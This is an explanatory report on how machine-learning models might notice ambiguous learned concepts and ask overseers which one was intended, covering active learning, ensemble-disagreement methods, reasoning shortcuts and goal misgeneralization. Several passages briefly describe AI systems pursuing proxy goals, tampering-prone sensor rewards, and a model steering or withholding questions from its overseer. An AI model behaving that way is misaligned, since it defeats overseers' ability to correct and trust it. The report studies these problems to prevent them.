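# When a Model Should Ask Its Overseer About a Concept It Has Learned

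## Asking what was meant instead of asking for labels

When a person teaches a machine-learning model by example, the examples can fit more than one idea. The model may learn an idea the person did not intend, and nobody will notice as long as both ideas give the same answers. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have studied whether a model could notice this itself and ask its *overseer* which idea was meant. The overseer is the person or group whose intentions the model should serve and who can answer its questions.

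The usual illustration is a story, probably untrue, about an army that wants a neural network to spot enemy tanks in a forest. Researchers photograph the forest with tanks on a sunny day and without tanks on a cloudy day, and the network learns to sort the photographs perfectly. It then fails on new pictures because it had learned to detect the weather, or just the brightness of the picture. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992. They differ on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, whether the other photographs showed empty woods or American tanks, and whether the network relied on the sky, the shadows or the way someone developed the film. The story probably began with a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s.

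The story still works as a parable because the photographs fit "tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" equally well. Each of these is a *candidate concept*, one of several readings that fit all the evidence so far. If the overseer meant tanks, then "sunny day" is a *proxy concept*, which matches the intended concept in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Underspecification* means that the evidence fits several candidates and doesn't determine which one is intended.

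The last term also has a more technical meaning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between training and deployment, and their example of a mismatch is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink carries real information about the diagnosis, so the best-scoring predictor has to use it, and two training runs should show the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, two runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with different shortcuts. In the tank case, the data do not favour the weather over the tanks, so asking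 the overseer could settle which was meant without reducing accuracy on the original photographs. A skin-cancer classifier told to ignore the ink would have to give up some accuracy on data like its training data.

### Why more labels may not help

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model asks a person for labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual loop. The learner trains on a few labelled examples, picks the example whose label looks most informative from a large unlabelled pool, gets that label from a person, adds it to the labelled set and trains again. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the example whose predicted label is least certain, which for a yes-or-no task is the one with a predicted probability nearest 0.5. *Query by committee* keeps several models that all fit the labels so far and picks the example on which their predictions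 differ most. In a toy problem that Settles uses, 30 well-chosen labels gave 90% accuracy, while 30 random ones gave 70%. Settles notes that the learner concentrates on the border between its two classes on the assumption that it can already explain the examples further away.

In the tank case that supposition is false. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on a reference site with a large AI alignment section, describes what would happen. The learner would probably find brightness first, because it is a very simple concept. After that, it only has to work out how bright a picture must be. It shows the overseer random fields of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness, and the overseer, who has no idea what is going on, truthfully answers that these are not tanks. The learner concludes that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks.

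Formally, the learner considers rules of the form "tank if $b(x) > t$", where $b(x)$ is the brightness of picture $x$ and $t$ is an unknown threshold. It is uncertain only about $t$. If each question halves the interval in which $t$ can lie, ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The learner is then very sure of its threshold, but none of the ten questions tested whether brightness was the right quantity. The meaningless pictures also occur in practice. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a network composed its own handwritten characters for people to label, and many of them contained no recognisable symbol.

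*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with points on a plane. One coordinate determines the true label and the other only correlates with it, so most of the data lie along a diagonal and the classifier draws a tilted border. The tilt leaves large regions where the classifier is confidently wrong. Uncertainty sampling never queries those regions, because it picks points near the border, which the classifier mostly gets right already and learns little from.

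How many labels this wastes in practice is less clear than the toy example suggests. The same paper reports a test on images of digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed in 10% of the pool. It counted the labels each method needed to reach a given accuracy on the group of images that method handled worst. Uncertainty sampling took about 350 labels to reach 60% and 736 to reach 70%, and never reached 80%. The paper's own method, which uses records of where each image came from to choose images, took 67, 106 and 427 labels to reach the same three levels. Random selection never reached even 60%. In this test, then, uncertainty sampling used far more labels than the paper's method but still did much better than random selection.

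*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence for letting a model choose which examples to have labelled. The experiment used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background. A vision model pretrained on a large general image collection chose the mismatched birds far more often than chance. It needed a fifth of the labels that random sampling needed to reach the same accuracy, and with equal labels it finished 11 percentage points ahead. The same kind of network without pretraining gained nothing from choosing its own examples, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the pretrained network already represents bird type and background as separate features, so a waterbird standing in a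 field gives it conflicting evidence about the label.

A waterbird in a field is a *discriminating example*, one on which the candidate concepts give different answers. Asking for labels can therefore resolve the ambiguity when the learner already has both concepts and the pool contains discriminating examples. The learner in the parable has only the concept of brightness, and if nobody photographed a tank on a cloudy day, it has no such example to choose.

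Even a well-chosen label may fail to change what the model has learned. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that standard practice adds the new answers to the old data and weights every example equally. Fifty answers added to 5,000 existing labels make up about 1% of the training data. A large network can also memorise the fifty as exceptions and keep using the background for everything else. An overseer who labels a picture of a tank under cloud to correct a general idea may therefore change only the model's answer for that picture.

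### Three kinds of question

A learner can ask about an example in two ways, and it can also ask about the idea behind the examples.

A *label query*, such as "Is there a tank in this photograph?", asks for the right output for one example. Ordinary active learning consists almost entirely of these queries.

A learner can also ask for the value of a named concept in one example, such as "is the wing blue?" This suits the models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which first predict a list of human-readable attributes from an image and then predict the final label from those attributes alone. A person can correct an attribute, and the model then uses the corrected value to predict the label. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) lets the model choose which attributes to ask about, based on how unsure it is of the value,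 how much the value would change the final prediction, and how much effort the answer takes. With five such questions, accuracy was 5 to 10% higher than with competing methods on sets of bird photographs and medical X-rays. These questions can be easier to answer than label queries, since someone who can't name a bird's species can usually tell what colour its wing is. But the designers fix the list of attributes beforehand, and an answer about one bird's wing doesn't establish whether wing colour ought to matter.

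In a *concept query*, the model asks the overseer which concept or intent they mean, such as "do you mean tanks, or sunny days?" One answer covers every photograph, including future ones. The rest of this report is about concept queries, and it discusses the other two kinds of question where they help to answer one. A label query about an example that the candidate concepts would label differently often serves the same purpose as a concept query, and is easier to answer.

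People learning a task seem to prefer asking about the general idea to asking for labels. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed 12 people videos of simple tasks with coloured blocks and bins and let them ask whatever they liked before trying the tasks themselves. They asked about 40 questions each, most of them yes-or-no questions. Of these 40 or so, 82% concerned some feature of the task in general, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?", 14% asked for a label, meaning whether a particular action or attempt was right, and 4% requested a demonstration. When the researchers had a robot put such questions to people who were teaching it, the teachers found the feature questions the smartest and the label questions the easiest to answer. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, in *Asking useful questions*, suspected that people often prefer richer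 questions to label queries, and studied this with a game in which players wrote their own questions.

Twelve people is a small sample, and the set-up probably understates the case for asking what was meant. Cakmak and Thomaz told participants not to ask what the tasks were for, reasoning that nobody could explain such a purpose to a robot. This ruled out the most direct concept query. Their reasoning was reasonable in 2012 but is much weaker for a model that reads and writes ordinary language.

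### The problem as alignment researchers stated it

Alignment researchers took up the tank story for a different reason. They worried that a system that learns values from examples could make the same mistake with much worse results. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines training data that rate happy people highly and pointless suffering poorly. The simplest pattern in the data may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A system that learned this pattern might build cheap animatronic figures that act happy, because nobody thought to include such figures in the data with a low rating. Soares concludes that a safe learner must identify dimensions that could plausibly matter but on which it has no data, and ask its operators about them.

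Soares also saw how this could go wrong. A learner might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether the people need brains only after the programmers had lost interest. The training data don't answer any of these questions, and the learner can't tell which to ask first without a sense of what people care about. Any data set leaves an enormous number of things unspecified, so a model that only detects gaps will never run out of questions.

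In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made this the first of eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, under the name *inductive ambiguity identification*. In their version of the tank story, the sunny photographs showed Soviet tanks and the cloudy ones American tanks. They wanted a classifier given these photographs to recognise that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user for clarification. They sought robust techniques for detecting this kind of ambiguity and querying the user "only when necessary". They had in mind guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", so a method that is right 95% of the time would not be enough.

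They thought existing methods partly solved the problem. A classifier that tracks its uncertainty could have a variable for how much light levels matter, and would then be unsure about exactly the right pictures. But they wrote that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice. They also objected that active learning usually assumes either a very simple set of possible rules or test data that resemble the training data. In their example, the classifier itself causes the test data to differ, because the Soviets hear about it and start disguising their tanks.

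Most of the remedies Taylor and colleagues discuss still rely on the user to label examples. The learner finds or makes a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and the user's label rules out the brightness rule. Arbital goes further and suggests the learner ask what a person looking through the photographs would ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" The person would describe the difference in words or, if it were easier, make new pictures that distinguish the categories. Classical active learning assumes the basic idea is right and looks for the concept's exact boundary. Arbital holds that the learner should first notice that the overseer could have been trying to convey any of several ideas.

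A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that noticing the ambiguity was the hard part. The commenter argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two rival classifications of a new image, so the open question was whether the system would be motivated to use that knowledge. The reply on the page was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", cannot take those notions for granted each time it meets a basic ambiguity. That is true of a system that starts with no knowledge. But the objection is stronger now that a language model can list "tanks" and "the weather" as readings of those photographs without any special method. For a model that already knows a great deal about people, the objection seems stronger than the reply, and more of the difficulty lies in deciding when to ask and getting the model to do so.

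### A set of candidates and a probability for each

Most of the methods for all this share one picture. The model keeps a list of candidate concepts and gives each a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how likely the overseer is to have meant it. The numbers add up to 1. Suppose that, before seeing any photographs, the model gives "tank" 0.5, "bright picture" 0.3 and "sunny day" 0.2. Bayes' rule says how evidence $D$ should change the probability of a candidate $h$:

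$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The update multiplies each candidate's old probability by the probability it gave the evidence, then rescales the results so that they total 1. All three candidates predict every label in the two piles perfectly, so each is multiplied by the same number and the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A thousand more photographs of the same sort would not change them.

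The overseer labels a photograph of a tank under a dark sky as "tank". If overseers mislabel one picture in twenty, this label has a probability of 0.95 under the "tank" candidate and 0.05 under each of the other two. Multiplying by the candidates' earlier probabilities gives 0.475, 0.015 and 0.01, and after rescaling, the probability of "tank" is 0.95. If the label had been "no tank", "bright picture" and "sunny day" would both have remained plausible, and separating them would have required a photograph such as an underexposed picture of a sunny day. A concept query could have settled the choice among all three in one exchange without a photograph, provided the overseer understood the question.

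The calculation can identify the intended concept only if that concept is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. The learner that asked about grey pixels had, in effect, given brightness a probability of 1, so no later evidence could raise the probability of any other candidate. The list should also include more than three candidates. "Tank on a sunny day" and "military vehicle" also fit all the photographs, and the picture of the tank under cloud would not rule out "military vehicle".

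The model first has to recognize that several concepts fit and identify them. It then has to describe them in terms a person can judge, since an overseer cannot choose between two patterns of numbers inside a network. Next it must decide whether the difference matters enough to interrupt anyone. Under the most cautious rules, it asks whenever the remaining candidates disagree about a case. If it decides to ask, it must choose the question and its form. The answer has to change the concept the model uses, not just how it treats the example that prompted the question. Developers have to train the model to do this habitually, watch for cases in which it gains by keeping quiet or steering the answer, and test whether it asks the right questions at the right times.

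## Finding out that several concepts fit

A model needs to know that more than one concept fits before it can ask which one the overseer meant. The probability a classifier attaches to its answer often gives no warning that several concepts fit, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a network reduces each photograph to two numbers, one for brightness and one for tank-like shapes. In the training photographs, the two numbers always have the same sign and brightness is three times as large, so a tank picture scores (3, 1) and a picture of empty woods scores (−3, −1). A logistic classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a total $z$, and gives "tank" the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training by gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. If the weights start at zero, brightness therefore ends up with three times the weight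 of shape and contributes nine times as much to the total. Say training stops when the total for a tank picture is 10, with 9 from brightness and 1 from shape.

A tank under a dark sky scores (−3, 1). The total is −9 + 1 = −8, so the classifier gives "no tank" a probability of 99.97%. Its tank feature contradicted the other feature, but the output showed almost no trace of the conflict. If the two signals had been equally strong, the total would have been −5 + 5 = 0 and the probability 50%. Ordinary uncertainty therefore reveals a rival concept only when the network represents both concepts about equally strongly.

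Large networks seem to behave similarly. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) note in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that standard training tends to settle on the most salient features. In their chest X-ray example, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

One way to find out whether several concepts fit is to train an *ensemble* of networks from different random starting points and see where they disagree. This method is limited because every network has the same bias towards simple solutions. In the two-number example, every restart drifts towards weights in the ratio 3 to 1. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes this point about linear classifiers trained on the same inputs, which all converge on the same solution because the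 loss has a single minimum. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a similar collapse among several output layers that share one frozen network. Two runs of a large network can still pick different shortcuts, as D'Amour and colleagues found, so disagreement between runs should be taken seriously, but agreement is much weaker evidence that only one concept fits.

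### Training a network to disagree with itself

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, is designed to produce the disagreement. In their running example, a classifier learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit these pictures perfectly. The label for a single picture of a cow in a desert would show which rule the overseer meant.

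DivDis needs the labelled pictures and also a pile of unlabelled ones from the setting in which people will use the classifier, including some cows in deserts. It trains one network with a shared body and several small output layers, or *heads*. Each head has to get the labelled pictures right. On the unlabelled pictures, a penalty pushes each pair of heads towards statistical independence. The penalty is the mutual information between their predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$:

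$$I_{ij}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

The mutual information between two heads measures how far their joint predictions are from what they would be if the heads were independent. Suppose the pictures are split equally among cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Two heads that both classify by background always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background agree on half the pictures, and one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero.

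Why not simply reward disagreement? Because a head could then copy its neighbour and flip every answer. It would disagree everywhere while using exactly the same feature. Mutual information catches this, since a perfect opposite also scores one bit. It has a loophole of its own, though: a head that calls every unlabelled picture a cow is independent of everything. So a further term, $R_i$, keeps head $i$'s overall mix of answers near an expected mix. The full loss is

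$$\sum_i \big(E_i+\lambda_2 R_i\big)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I_{ij}$$

where $E_i$ is head $i$'s ordinary classification loss on the labelled pictures and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the other terms.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. These are label queries about discriminating examples, and very few are needed. Lee, Yao and Finn altered the waterbird photographs so that every labelled bird stood on its matching background, and did something similar with a set of celebrity portraits. With 4 labels, DivDis did better on the worst-handled group of images than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis because the fine-tuning methods didn't learn from the unlabelled pictures, but a person's labels usually cost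 more than unlabelled pictures do.

On the altered bird photographs, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Using labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to classify the photographs by the bird itself.

Lee, Yao and Finn also tried choosing a head without any new labels. Each picture in this test joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle matters can choose between the heads from the heat maps for a single training picture, which is very nearly a concept query with heat maps in place of words.

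*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method implicitly assumes the concepts are independent in the unlabelled pile. For two evenly balanced concepts, independence means disagreeing on half the pictures. If only one picture in ten shows an animal on the wrong background, a head that correctly classifies the animal and a head that correctly classifies the background share about half a bit of information, and the penalty pushes them away from the right answer. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), a method from the same time as DivDis, trains for maximal disagreement and works best when the concepts conflict on every picture.

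ACE, the newer method, only needs a lower limit on how often the concepts conflict. It finds the pictures on which the heads already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on only those pictures. Daniels and colleagues varied the true rate of conflict across six datasets. DivDis did best at 50% and *Agree to Disagree* at 100%, while ACE with its limit at 10% beat both when the true rate was 10%. It did less well as conflicts became more common, so someone still has to guess or estimate the limit.

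On the original waterbird photographs, ACE's better setting and DivDis scored similarly on the type of bird, at 92.8% and 91.0%. Each method's other head was supposed to learn the background, and on that ACE scored 90.7% and DivDis 72.9%. You don't need the second head if you only want a bird classifier, but you do if you want to ask the overseer "birds or backgrounds?", and a head that mixes the two would make that question unclear.

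Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a problem closer to AI safety, in which "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" both fit all the trusted data but differ when someone tampers with the sensors. On one of two benchmarks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method at telling real successes from faked ones, without using any of the untrusted sensor readings. The language models were small, with at most a billion parameters.

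Other work tries to do without the unlabelled examples. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains models to disagree without a separate set of unusual examples. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues use an image generator to make pictures that can lead the heads to disagree.

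Researchers have also applied this idea to reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) puts 100 heads on a reward model and treats each as a possible reading of what people prefer. It then weights head $k$ in proportion to $e^{-L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the number of mistakes the head makes on a few comparisons labelled by a particular user. This is close to the Bayesian update for tanks and sunny days, with heads as the candidates. Training doesn't force the heads to differ, so the method relies on adding a different fixed random network to each head's output, and to some degree on luck.

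The gains were uneven. On a general benchmark, a two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% before the change, 88.5% with five labels per test set and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights would have given 93.1%, so better heads existed than the ones found with five or ten labels. On one subset, "donotanswer", a larger model improved from 58.6% to 69.1% with five labels.

### Right answers from misunderstood concepts

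Unlike the heads in DivDis, the concepts in a neuro-symbolic system have names. A neural network picks out these concepts in an input, and written rules turn them into an answer. People usually label only the answers, so a system can learn to get them right by attaching the wrong meanings to its concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *reasoning shortcut*.

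Their example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose the output named "red light" also fires for pedestrians, and the one named "pedestrian" never fires. The car still stops whenever it should, so checking its stops and starts on similar roads won't expose the mistake. But if someone adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it could drive into a person, because only the "red light" output fires.

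Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured how confident neuro-symbolic systems are in concepts they have mixed up. In one test, the systems had to add two handwritten digits. The training pairs left the meaning of every digit except 0 ambiguous. If 2 and 3 only ever appear together, for example, a system can swap them and still answer 5. The systems got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. For one of them, DeepProbLog, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 69 percentage points for digits and 2 for sums, so a user who checked only its confidence in the sums would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

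BEARS accepts that the shortcuts will be there and tries to make the system unsure about the affected concepts. It trains several concept networks one after another. Network $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y\mid x)+\gamma_1\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_t(C\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}p_j(C\mid x)\Big)+\gamma_2\,H\big(p_t(C\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer and $C$ the concepts. The first term rewards right answers. The second rewards a reading of the concepts that differs from the average over the networks so far, and the third rewards uncertainty ($H$ is entropy). In the driving case, one network may call both pedestrians and red lights "red light" while another calls both "pedestrian". Their average is split evenly on both. It stays sure about green lights, because a network that confused those with pedestrians would make wrong driving decisions and lose out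 on the first term.

The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the concepts, in percentage points, with DeepProbLog as the underlying system.

| | Digits, familiar pairs | Digits, new pairs | Driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69 | 87 | 84 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 64 | 77 | 79 |
| BEARS | 37 | 38 | 58 |

An ordinary ensemble barely helps here either. BEARS helps a great deal but still leaves the system far too confident, especially on real driving images. In the digit test, BEARS at least gave high uncertainty in the right places, which were all the digits except 0.

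Marconato and colleagues then had the system use this uncertainty to choose which objects' concepts a person should label. The task involved simple coloured shapes, and the system began with concept labels for 10 red squares. With BEARS, its accuracy on concepts passed 90% after 50 queries. Without BEARS, its choices were no better than random selection, and accuracy levelled off at around 75% with either method. Every version gave accurate final answers throughout, so checking only those answers would not have revealed a need to ask.

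### The agent that asked at the wrong moment

BEARS uses a list of concepts that people wrote. An agent that learns from reward alone has no such list, and its internal features may leave out something its overseer considers central. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*.

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. In testing, the coin could be anywhere, but the agent jumped over it and ran on to the wall at the right-hand end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent but pursues a proxy for the intended goal.

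Making the training levels slightly more varied may not stop an agent from learning a proxy goal instead of the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere if levels that separate the two goals make up 1% of training and training ends with a score within 1% of the best possible. They propose using an adversary to find the levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible. This requires a reward that is already correct on those levels, so somebody must have decided in advance which goal is intended. Where no level available before deployment separates the goals, they suggest asking for help as one alternative.

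Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help at any step. A second agent, trained on the test levels, stood in for the overseer and supplied the next move. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels, each generated from a different random seed, and compared different triggers for asking while keeping the rate of asking equal.

Five triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its most likely move or a high entropy over all its moves. Each fired when the measure passed a threshold taken from training. All five did better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the far wall. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

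Two further triggers detected unusual observations with an anomaly detector, which learns a tight region around the training data and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. The detector barely improved on action uncertainty when applied to the raw screen, perhaps because a coin is only a few pixels, but it did better when applied to the agent's internal features. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat all five uncertainty triggers and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

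Two policies were trained directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, in order to find out how much better a trigger could be. This would be cheating in practice, but it shows what information was available. Both policies did far better than every other trigger, and even better than the expert playing alone. One saw the screen, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. The other saw only the original agent's internal features, and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins were often placed in the test levels.

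Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges already worked well and the policy had little need to detect anything subtler. Trying to decode the coin's position directly from the features would have been a stronger test. Still, the explanation fits the rest of the results. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that compared ways of asking in 19 environments, found a similar pattern. In 15 of them, policies that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's features or action probabilities. Random asking was again among the strong methods, and no method came first in more than three environments.

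Each of these requests gave the agent a move for the current step, from which it learned nothing, so none of them was a concept query. The answer to "Do you want the coin or the right-hand end?" would have applied to every level, but an agent with no feature for coins cannot ask that question.

### What pretraining changes

The CoinRun agent learned its features from a reward that never required it to tell coins from walls. A network pretrained on a large, varied collection has had to tell many more things apart. Tamkin and colleagues, whose pretrained network picked out waterbirds on land for labelling, checked whether this explained its success. They trained linear classifiers to predict the bird type and background type from the network's second-to-last layer. Both were far easier to predict from the pretrained network than from one without pretraining. This resembles the equal-strength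 case in the calculation with brightness and shape.

The savings in labels were smaller than fivefold on data less artificial than the bird photographs. Random sampling needed 1.8 times as many labels for animals in wildlife-camera pictures, 1.6 times as many for finding people in photographs where they usually appeared with buildings, and 1.3 times as many for Amazon reviews. The breadth of pretraining also seemed to matter, since a network pretrained on a smaller image collection did no better than random sampling on the wildlife pictures. *Plex* (2022) reports a similar effect for other large pretrained models, which reached the same accuracy with 20 to 30% fewer labels than they needed under random selection.

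A pretrained model may well contain the rival concept already, but it won't necessarily be uncertain between the two. If training on the task gives one feature most of the weight, the model can contain both concepts and still be 99.97% sure. Methods like DivDis and ACE remain useful for such a model because they give the weaker feature its own head.

### When the intended concept is missing

All these methods compare candidates with one another, so they fail without warning when the intended concept isn't among them. In the tank example, removing "tank" from the list leaves "bright picture" with a probability of 0.6 and "sunny day" with 0.4. The overseer then labels a tank under a dark sky as "tank". Under each candidate, that label had a probability of only 0.05, so multiplying gives 0.03 and 0.02, and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, even though the label contradicts both candidates.

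The surprise shows up only in the total before rescaling, which was 0.05. Ten such labels in a row would have a joint probability of about one in ten trillion, and a learner that tracked this number could conclude that its list was wrong. But it would have to receive those labels first. Both remaining candidates classify a dark picture as "no tank", so a learner that asks only where its candidates disagree will never choose that picture. It will ask about underexposed photographs of sunny days, decide between its two wrong concepts, and stop. Choosing some questions at random would avoid this problem, because random questions don't depend on the list, though most of the answers will be uninformative.

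Something like this may have happened to the reward-model method on a different kind of data. Lee, Williams and colleagues tried it on four datasets in which the setting changes between training and use, including wildlife pictures and satellite images, and it did no better than giving every head equal weight. They suspect that none of the heads, alone or in combination, behaved as the new setting required. A longer list won't necessarily help. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads can meet the requirement to disagree by relying on unrelated features, which fills the list with candidates nobody could have meant. BEARS avoids this problem only for concepts that someone has written into its rules. If the rules don't include "cyclist", disagreement about pedestrians and red lights won't add it.

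The missing concept then has to come from outside the set being compared. A language model can propose more interpretations in words, and some robots look for features that their teacher's demonstrations covered poorly. The overseer can also supply the concept, provided the question allows the answer "neither".

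## Describing a learned concept so that a person can judge it

The heads that DivDis trains are identified only by number. Before a model can ask "do you mean tanks, or sunny days?", someone has to work out that one head responds to tanks and another to sunlight. Such a *concept description* states in words what an internal feature or learned behaviour stands for, and it may be wrong.

A wrong description can lead the overseer to approve the wrong concept or reject the right one. Suppose the network's main feature measures brightness but is described as "contains a tank". The overseer, who wants a tank detector, approves it. The network keeps using brightness with the overseer's apparent consent, although the overseer never saw that concept. Or suppose the feature does detect tanks but is described as "large green objects". The overseer rejects it, and the developers train the network to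 stop using the right concept.

The overseer's answer can't reveal either mistake. Suppose the feature is equally likely to detect tanks or brightness, and the describing method produces "contains a tank" for 90% of tank detectors and 30% of brightness detectors. When that description appears, the chance that the feature detects tanks is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The overseer's approval leaves the chance at 75%, because an overseer who wants a tank detector would approve that description whichever feature it was produced for. Someone therefore has to check the description against the feature before asking the overseer.

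Researchers have three main ways to get descriptions. They can name a network's units before training, find features afterwards and have a language model name them, or train a model to describe its own behaviour.

### Names chosen before training

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training. Koh and colleagues build one from an ordinary network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept. Their knee X-ray model has ten of these units, which represent features radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The first part of the network, $g$, turns an X-ray $x$ into ten values, and the second part, $f$, turns those values into a grade of arthritis, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. The training data include the grade and the radiologists' values for all ten concepts.

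The two parts can learn separately, with $f$ learning from the radiologists' own values. They can also learn jointly, by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ penalises a wrong grade, $L_{C_j}$ penalises a wrong value for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. On the bird photographs, joint training cut the error in naming the species to 20%, from 24% with separate training. But it also gives each unit a reason to carry more than its name suggests, since anything extra that helps with the final answer lowers the first term.

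Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by training X-ray models with just one of the ten concepts. They compared these models with a predictor that received only the radiologists' true value for that concept. If a unit held only its concept, the model using it should not have predicted much better than the comparison predictor. For one concept, the comparison predictor had a typical error of 0.80, while the jointly trained model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. The unit was labelled as a single symptom but was evidently passing on much of the information about the arthritis grade. With separate training the error was 0.79, so that unit passed on little beyond its concept.

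A unit can do this and still predict its own concept accurately. Suppose the bone-spur unit outputs 0.9 for patients with spurs and severe arthritis, and 0.6 for patients with spurs and mild arthritis. Both values count as "spur present", so the unit looks perfectly accurate, but $f$ can infer the severity from the difference. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this *task leakage*, and defines it as a unit carrying more information about the final answer than the true concept does. Rounding every value to yes or no before $f$ receives it would mostly prevent this.

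Rounding doesn't help when a unit responds to the wrong thing altogether. Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps of the pixels that influenced each unit in the bird model. The "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird and the "leg colour" unit did not respond to the leg, even with separate training. They suspect that heat maps may not suit this kind of model. The labels may also explain the result. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. A unit that recognises crows by their beaks can then match the "black wing" label for every crow.

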